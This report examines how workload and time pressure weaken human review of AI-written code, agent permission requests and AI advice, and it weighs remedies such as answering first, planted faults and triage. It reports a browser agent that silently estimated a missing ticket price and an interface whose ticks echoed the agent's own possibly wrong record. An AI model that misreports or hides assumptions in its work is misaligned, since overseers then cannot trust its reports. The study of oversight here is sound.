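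By April 2026, each active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and the company attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI. The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load had roughly doubled. The typical pull request had also grown from 35 lines to 61.

The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that got a human comment fell from 39% to 21%. The total also grew, so the number without a human review and the number without a human comment rose faster than their shares did. The table shows the resulting counts, starting from 100 pull requests.

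| Human review | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

Reviewers as a group commented on more pull requests than before, but nine times as many as before were merged without any human review. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have reached a capacity limit, doing a fixed amount of careful work and approving the rest without close review. Automated reviewers covered much of the gap, as the share of pull requests they reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

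Reviewers don't seem to have given AI-written code less scrutiny. When He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were just as likely as the others to get a human review and received about 9% more comments. They also took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review. The decline in review therefore seems to reflect the total volume of work more than special trust in AI authors.

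The study by He and colleagues didn't measure how many minutes reviewers spent on each pull request, and a longer wait can mean more careful reading or just a longer queue. Late in the study, the company also began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval instead of asking for human review, so no reviewer was rushed in those cases. Tiredness may have contributed a little, since activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%.

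### Why flat revert rates are weak evidence

The share of pull requests that were merged changed little, from 91% to about 85%. Programmers often revert a change that has caused a problem, and the share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but not as proof that reviewers were still catching the errors.

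The merge rate is a poor measure of quality because reviewers decide what to merge. If they become more lenient, the rate will stay high even if the code gets worse. Reverts are better evidence, but they include only the faults that somebody notices and chooses to fix by reverting the change.

Suppose 4 in 100 changes contain a serious fault. At first, reviewers catch two, and users notice one of the other two, which leads to one revert. Later, reviewers catch only one, so three get through. If users notice only one of those three because the faults are subtler, the revert rate stays the same, but two faults remain in the product unnoticed instead of one.

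Some of the company's figures could reflect an increase in faults. At the level of AI use in April 2026, bug fixes per developer had grown 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. But the records don't show whether these fixes were for new AI-written code or for old problems that developers finally had time to fix. In the two weeks after making an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to fix a bug in the same part of the code than to add a feature there. This test would miss faults that a colleague fixed or that took more than two weeks to appear.

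It is also possible that AI-written code had fewer faults, or that the automated reviewers caught what people used to catch. To find out, the company could ask experienced reviewers to examine a random sample of merged changes without time pressure and without seeing the earlier verdicts.

### Evidence from other software projects

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations involved in AI. Humans reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI throughout the study. The rate for those with signs of AI was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared after adjustment for differences between contributors. The gap may therefore be due more to who uses AI than to how reviewers treat its code.

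The rate was much lower for "fleet operators", the study's term for what are apparently people who run many AI agents at once. In repositories that were active throughout, their typical review rate was 40%, down from about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use. Most of the gap between them and other contributors therefore already existed. Human comments per thousand lines also fell, which could mean that reviewers paid less attention, but this figure would also fall if pull requests got longer and received the same number of comments.

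*On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests people wrote jointly with AI closed without an explicit review. Contributors who didn't own any of the code got these pull requests approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. This is worrying because outsiders are presumably more likely to misunderstand how a change will affect the rest of a project.

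However, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of the five AI agents it covered drew more comments than human ones, even though those from all five merged faster on average. Agents and people may have worked on different kinds of task, and comment counts can mislead if they include automated reviewers, which wrote about half of all comments at the company that He and colleagues studied.

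### Approving what AI agents ask to do

AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, often ask permission before running a command or changing a file. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which users get so many requests that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. Theirs is a position paper and doesn't measure how common this is. They also cite evidence that experienced developers take shortcuts, such as relying on an agent's plan to predict what it will do or assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests.

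Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission requests. This figure alone doesn't show that they were careless. If one of 100 requests is harmful, a user who refuses seven might have caught it or might have refused only harmless ones.

Users can also turn off approval requests. Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Some experienced users may have stopped approving every step so that they could watch for signs of trouble, while others may have got tired of the requests. These two groups would need different interfaces.

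Approval fatigue also differs from time pressure. A user who approves the 200th request of the day without reading it may have plenty of time but expect to find nothing wrong, like someone on a long watch for rare signals. The agent usually waits for an answer, so there is often no deadline, but each second of reading delays the work. Someone who runs several agents at once has a queue of requests and more reason to hurry. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, warn that oversight of such systems can become saturated before people can intervene.

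A company could begin to separate these causes by recording how long users look at each request, how many requests are waiting and how long each user has been working. It would also need to include some requests that users should refuse. Haste would be the more likely cause if users missed these mainly when other requests were waiting. If they missed them just as often with an empty queue, giving them more time would probably not help.

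## Trials of ways to protect checking

If people miss a tool's errors mainly when other work is waiting, the obvious remedy is to give them more time. But employers usually hurry people because time is expensive, so researchers have also tested ways to help people catch more errors in the same amount of time. Only a few of their trials set a deadline. The others show whether a measure helps people check, but not whether it still helps under time pressure.

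### More time per case

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, asked 47 people online to predict whether students would pass or fail a class. Participants saw facts about each student, such as absences and past failures, beside an AI's prediction. They practised on 15 students and were told that the AI was 85% accurate, then judged 36 more with 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each. The experimenters had reversed the AI's correct prediction for eight of the 36.

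Participants rejected 48% of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. The trend was significant, but there were only 94 chances to catch a reversed prediction at each time limit. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about 1.5 to 27 percentage points.

If 5% of a tool's outputs were wrong, going from 10 to 25 seconds per item would catch about one more error in every 100 items and add 25 minutes of work. Participants had to wait for the full time before moving on, so they gained nothing by answering early. In the model of the best checking time, each second of checking therefore has no downside. Staff who can go home when the queue is empty might leave much of a longer time limit unused.

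### Making people wait

A tool can also slow people down by delaying its answer. Park (2020), in *Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction*, varied how quickly an algorithm gave advice on simple visual recognition tasks. When the advice came more slowly, people followed good algorithms more and bad ones somewhat less. In interviews, participants said they often used the wait to think about the task and compare the algorithm's estimate with their own. A delay presumably helps only if people can see the evidence while they wait.

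Delays may also change how much people trust a tool, whatever the quality of its advice. *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic but not human* (2020) attributes this loss of trust to a belief that prediction is easy for algorithms, so people don't see slowness as a sign of care. However, Neuroscience News' *Faster AI Isn’t Always Perceived as Better* warns that people may think a slow response is a better one and trust it too much. Because trust could rise or fall, a company that adds a delay should measure how many errors its staff catch.

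Park compared fast and slow algorithms, not hurried and unhurried people. Under a fixed deadline, a delay leaves less time to consider the advice. Delays can also take up the whole working day, since a 30-second wait on each of 840 items adds up to seven hours.

### Answering before seeing the advice

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested a 30-second wait and two other "cognitive forcing functions", steps that interrupt a quick judgement and make people think. In one, participants answered before they saw the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. In the other, they saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. The AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

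The table shows how well people chose the ingredient to remove. In the "shown at once" designs, the suggestion and its explanation appeared with the picture.

| | No AI | Shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right choice, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right choice when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs more than tripled the share of the AI's errors that people corrected, but people without any AI still did much better on the meals the AI got wrong. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly.

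Overall accuracy barely changed, so people must have done worse on meals where the AI was right. The published averages imply that their accuracy on those meals fell from about 72% to 67%. This loss would matter more with a more accurate AI. If the AI were wrong on 5% of meals instead of 25% and people reacted in the same way, forcing them to think would lower overall accuracy by about four points, even though they would correct more of the AI's errors. An employer would have to decide whether those errors are serious enough that correcting more of them justifies the loss.

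Buçinca and colleagues also divided participants by how much they enjoyed effortful thinking, and concluded that the forcing designs mainly helped those who enjoyed it more. In that group, agreement with the AI's wrong choices fell from 77% to 57%. In the other group it fell from 50% to 37%, but this drop was not significant. However, the share who found the right ingredient despite the AI's error rose by a similar amount in both groups, from 8% to 29% among those who enjoyed effortful thinking more and from 9% to 26% among the rest. The groups differed more clearly on the full task, which included finding the best replacement.

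Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex. They also rated them slightly lower on trust and on wanting to use the system often, but these differences were not significant. Across all the designs, people who liked and trusted the system less did better when the AI was wrong. A company that picks the version its staff prefer may therefore get one that makes errors harder to catch.

Buçinca's participants had no deadline. In Swaroop's study, when participants were under time pressure, those who answered the puzzle before seeing the advice agreed with poor advice less often than those who saw both together, but they took about a third longer. Looking before seeing the advice also seemed to protect checking among hurried luggage screeners. Answering first is therefore one of the few measures with some support under time pressure.

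### Showing the aid's reasoning

In these experiments, transparency means showing why an automated aid gives its advice. This could save time because a checker can go straight to the questionable step. Tatasciore et al. (2024) found that people used an aid more accurately and made correct decisions faster when they saw more of its reasoning.

Tatasciore and Loft tested whether showing more of an aid's reasoning makes up for a lack of time, using two levels of transparency in their task with uncrewed vehicles. People again used the advice more accurately at the higher level, and they found the aid more trustworthy and easier to use. But the extra information did not reduce the harm from having 12 seconds instead of 25. A manager could reasonably adopt the clearer display, but it would not justify a shorter deadline. Similarly, people in the hotel-review experiment made good use of ChatGPT's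 explanations only when they had time.

AI agents produce much longer explanations. Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that carries out tasks in a web browser, lists its steps beside screenshots of the pages it visited. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched twelve people use it to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve results were wrong. In six cases the agent had estimated a child's ticket price because it couldn't find one, and only three of those users noticed.

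They then tried three shorter summaries on twelve people, eight of whom had been in the first study. With a flowchart of the agent's steps, people recognised 39% of the wrong answers. With a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they recognised 65%, but took about 525 seconds per task instead of 390. People used each summary on different tasks, so differences in task difficulty might explain some of these results. Several people who accepted a wrong answer said that the agent's process had looked reasonable.

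For the last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the list of requirements into the full record of steps. A green tick marked each requirement that the agent had met, and clicking it led to the evidence. Another twelve people checked four answers with this interface and four with the standard one. Half of the answers were wrong. A timer turned red after five minutes, but people could carry on.

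| | Standard interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Right verdicts | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Confidence after missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The third row is calculated from the published averages. Accuracy rose slightly, but only on the correct answers, two of which people had rejected with the standard interface. People were faster, but they missed just as many errors and felt surer of the answers they had wrongly accepted. With so few participants, the confidence interval for this increase in certainty only just excludes zero.

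The ticks may have contributed to this confidence, because the interface showed one whenever the agent recorded that it had met a requirement, even if the record was wrong. A checklist that draws on a source other than the agent would avoid this problem.

Both interfaces had the same soft time limit, so the study doesn't show how well either would work under a strict deadline. The new interface might do better, since a deadline of about 250 seconds would cut off many successful searches with the standard interface and fewer with the new one. It might do worse if hurried people counted the green ticks and stopped.

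### Planted test faults

At many airports, software occasionally adds the image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag. If the screener misses it, the software displays a message saying so. Planting faults in this way lets an employer calculate a miss rate, because it knows how many faults there were, a number that work records don't include. An employer needs about 60 planted faults to measure a miss rate near 20% to within ten percentage points.

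Planted faults may also keep people alert. Colquhoun found that detection depends on the share of items that are faulty, which suggests that people report faults more readily when faults are more frequent. Planted faults can also increase checking in the best-checking-time model. With the costs in the earlier example, a checker who believes that 1% of outputs are wrong has no reason to check. If her employer plants faults in another 4%, and she minds missing those as much as real ones, her best checking time becomes 11 seconds and she catches about 67% of both kinds.

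But if the true error rate is 1%, she would spend 1,100 seconds per 100 outputs to prevent a loss equivalent to about 400 seconds. Planting faults is worthwhile only when checkers underestimate the error rate or bear too little of the loss from a miss. Even then, each planted fault takes time to deal with.

It is hard to prove that planted weapons improve the detection of real ones, because real ones are so rare. High scores on planted images don't prove it, since screeners may learn to recognise those images by an unnatural edge, or because they come from a small library that screeners have seen many times. In a document, a planted error may be cruder than the mistakes an AI model makes.

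Even undetectable tests can give a misleading score. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a position paper on software security, explains why with a formula for the chance that an error gets past both the tool and its checker:

average error rate × average miss rate + covariance

The covariance is above zero when the tool makes more errors on items that the checker finds difficult. Suppose half of the items are easy and half are hard. On easy items, the tool errs 2% of the time and the checker misses 10% of errors. On hard items, the figures are 18% and 50%. Overall, 4.6% of items go out with an undetected error, compared with the 3% obtained by multiplying the average rates of 10% and 30%. If the employer planted faults at random, the checker would miss 30% of them, but she misses 46% of the tool's own errors.

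Ghanem proposes dividing the second miss rate by the first. A ratio of 1 means the checker's blind spots are unrelated to the tool's, and the ratio here is about 1.5. To calculate the ratio, an employer has to find the tool's own errors, for instance by having experts examine a sample of outputs without a deadline.

Apart from the eight planted errors, which were reversed predictions, the AI made 28 predictions, and 7 of them were wrong according to the students' exam results. Participants disagreed with only about 10% of those 28, whatever the time limit, so they caught at most about 40% of the AI's own errors. They caught 67% of the planted errors when they had 25 seconds. Extra time therefore seems to have helped mainly with the planted errors. Some of the AI's own errors may have been impossible to spot, because students with good records sometimes fail.

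### Sending time to the riskiest items

Triage means spending limited review time on the items most likely to be wrong. Suppose a checker has 500 seconds to review 100 items, five of which contain an error, and needs an average of ten seconds to find the error in a faulty item. She can spend five seconds on every item or 25 seconds on each of the 20 items with the highest risk scores. The table shows the results under the random-search law for 500 seconds and for half that time.

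| Plan | Errors caught in 500 seconds | In 250 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Even review of all 100 items | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Top 20 only, if they contain four of the five errors | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| Top 20 only, if they contain one of the five errors | 0.9 | 0.7 |

Concentrating the time catches almost twice as many errors if the risk score is good, and the advantage is larger when the checker has less time, but it catches fewer than half as many if the score is useless. The plans catch the same number if the top 20 items contain 43% of the errors, or 31% when the checker has only 250 seconds. The example ignores the time it takes to open each item, and including it would favour triage further.

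In a second experiment, Rastogi and colleagues tested a mild form of triage with 479 people. The AI had low confidence in half of its 40 predictions. Some participants got 25 seconds for each low-confidence prediction and 10 seconds for each of the others, while other participants got about 17.5 seconds for every prediction. Accuracy was 61.0% with triage and 61.5% without it, not a significant difference.

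The AI's confidence was probably too poor a guide to where its errors were. About 10 of its 16 errors (62.5%) were in the low-confidence half. In the search example, a checker who spent all 500 seconds on the 50 riskiest items would need those items to contain 62% of the errors to do as well as one who spread the time evenly over all the items. Participants may also have started to distrust the AI because they got long time limits only when it was likely to be wrong. They agreed with its high-confidence predictions 84% of the time, compared with 88% for people with equal time limits.

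Triage worked better when participants also saw whether the AI's confidence was high or low. They answered correctly in 43.8% of the cases where the AI was wrong and had low confidence, compared with 37.5% for participants who had the same time limits but no confidence label. No group saw the labels without triage, so it isn't clear how much the time limits contributed. People with no AI were right in 61.8% of the same cases, so even the best version of triage did not fully offset the harm from the AI's wrong advice.

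Triage also leaves high-confidence mistakes unchecked. In the search example, the 80 unreviewed items still contain one error, and an employer who never looked at them wouldn't know if that number rose to ten. The checker could look at two of the 80 at random, for 25 seconds each, and divide her remaining time among the top 20. She would then catch about 0.1 fewer errors per batch. After 90 batches she would have examined 180 of the 80-item groups' items, and found about two errors if each batch still had one among its 80, or about 20 if each had ten. She would notice a change that large but could miss a small increase.

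### Breaks, rotation and self-pacing

Breaks and job rotation address tiredness and long watches more than haste, and can make haste worse. A reviewer who checks 300 items an hour has 12 seconds for each. If she gets a ten-minute break but still has to finish 300, she has only 10 seconds for each, and by the search law her detection rate falls from 70% to 63%. The break has to improve her detection by more than the lost time reduces it, so employers should reduce the quota or have a colleague take over. Rotation avoids the loss if somebody else is always checking, but each change takes a little time.

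Letting people set their own pace addresses haste directly and need not take extra time. The inspectors who could move time from easy slides to hard ones found more defects than those who worked at the machine's pace. In effect, they triaged the slides by their own judgement instead of a risk score. But people who control their own pace can also go too fast, like the hotel-review participants who stopped well before their deadline. A shared quota with a minimum time per item might prevent this, although it wouldn't ensure that people use the time to check.

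### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias. It covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that rank job applicants. Companies that supply these systems must design them so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

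The Act sets no minimum time for a review and no maximum caseload, unlike the American rule limiting cervical slides. A court might decide that "support" includes enough time, but an employer could comply with the wording of Article 14 with a warning on the screen and a two-second review.

Warning people that a tool can make errors may still be worthwhile. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on personnel selection in which some people were told that the AI system could make errors and others that they were responsible for the decision. The people warned about errors checked the applicants' information more thoroughly than people who got only general instructions, but the people told about their responsibility did not. The experiment didn't vary how much time people had, and a warning can hardly help people who have no time to check.

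Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other features. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. In the face-matching example, hurried people were right on 24 of the aid's 100 errors. If two such people judged independently, at least one would object to 42, slightly more than the 37 that one unhurried person would reject. But they would probably find the same faces difficult, so the true gain would be smaller.

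These duties do not apply yet because an amendment postponed them, the National Law Review reported in July 2026 in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of how they are used, such as in recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

### Slower checks or none

If a rushed check catches very little, an organisation can slow it down or stop counting it as a safeguard. Slowing down makes most sense when more time would let the checker spot the error, and when the harm is serious and permanent. The crew who shot down the Tornado would probably have seen the computer's classification change if they had waited. But delay can also do harm, for example when patients wait longer for a scan result.

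The argument for removing human checkers starts with the errors they add. Suppose a tool is wrong on 5% of items and a hurried checker wrongly overrules 1% of its correct outputs. She improves overall accuracy only if she catches more than 19% of the tool's errors, and she would have to catch more to justify her wages. But if a missed error is 20 times as bad as a wrongly rejected output, she needs to catch only about 1% of the errors to do more good than harm.

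A nominal check can also make other safeguards seem unnecessary. A hospital that believes a doctor reviews every AI result may not pay for a second test, and a supplier can blame the doctor when something goes wrong. Removing the check would make the lack of review obvious. But it would also remove the one person who might notice a gross failure, such as a tool that suddenly approves everything, and it may be illegal. Kupfer and colleagues note that EU data protection law restricts important decisions based solely on automated processing, and they cite the argument that passive approval doesn't count as oversight.

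Ghanem argues that other software can take over some checks if it doesn't tend to miss the same errors as the first tool. Ordinary programs that follow fixed rules, for example, can reliably find certain faults in code. He says people are still needed to decide what a system should do, to answer for the results and to stop it in an emergency. How much a system may do alone should depend on how serious, reversible and urgent its actions are, how easily someone can verify them, and whether an attacker might interfere.

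By those criteria, a software company could let an automated test approve small changes that take a minute to undo, and spend the saved time slowly reviewing changes to its payment system. Before removing any reviewers, it could recheck a sample of the changes they approved to see how many errors they could have caught with more time.
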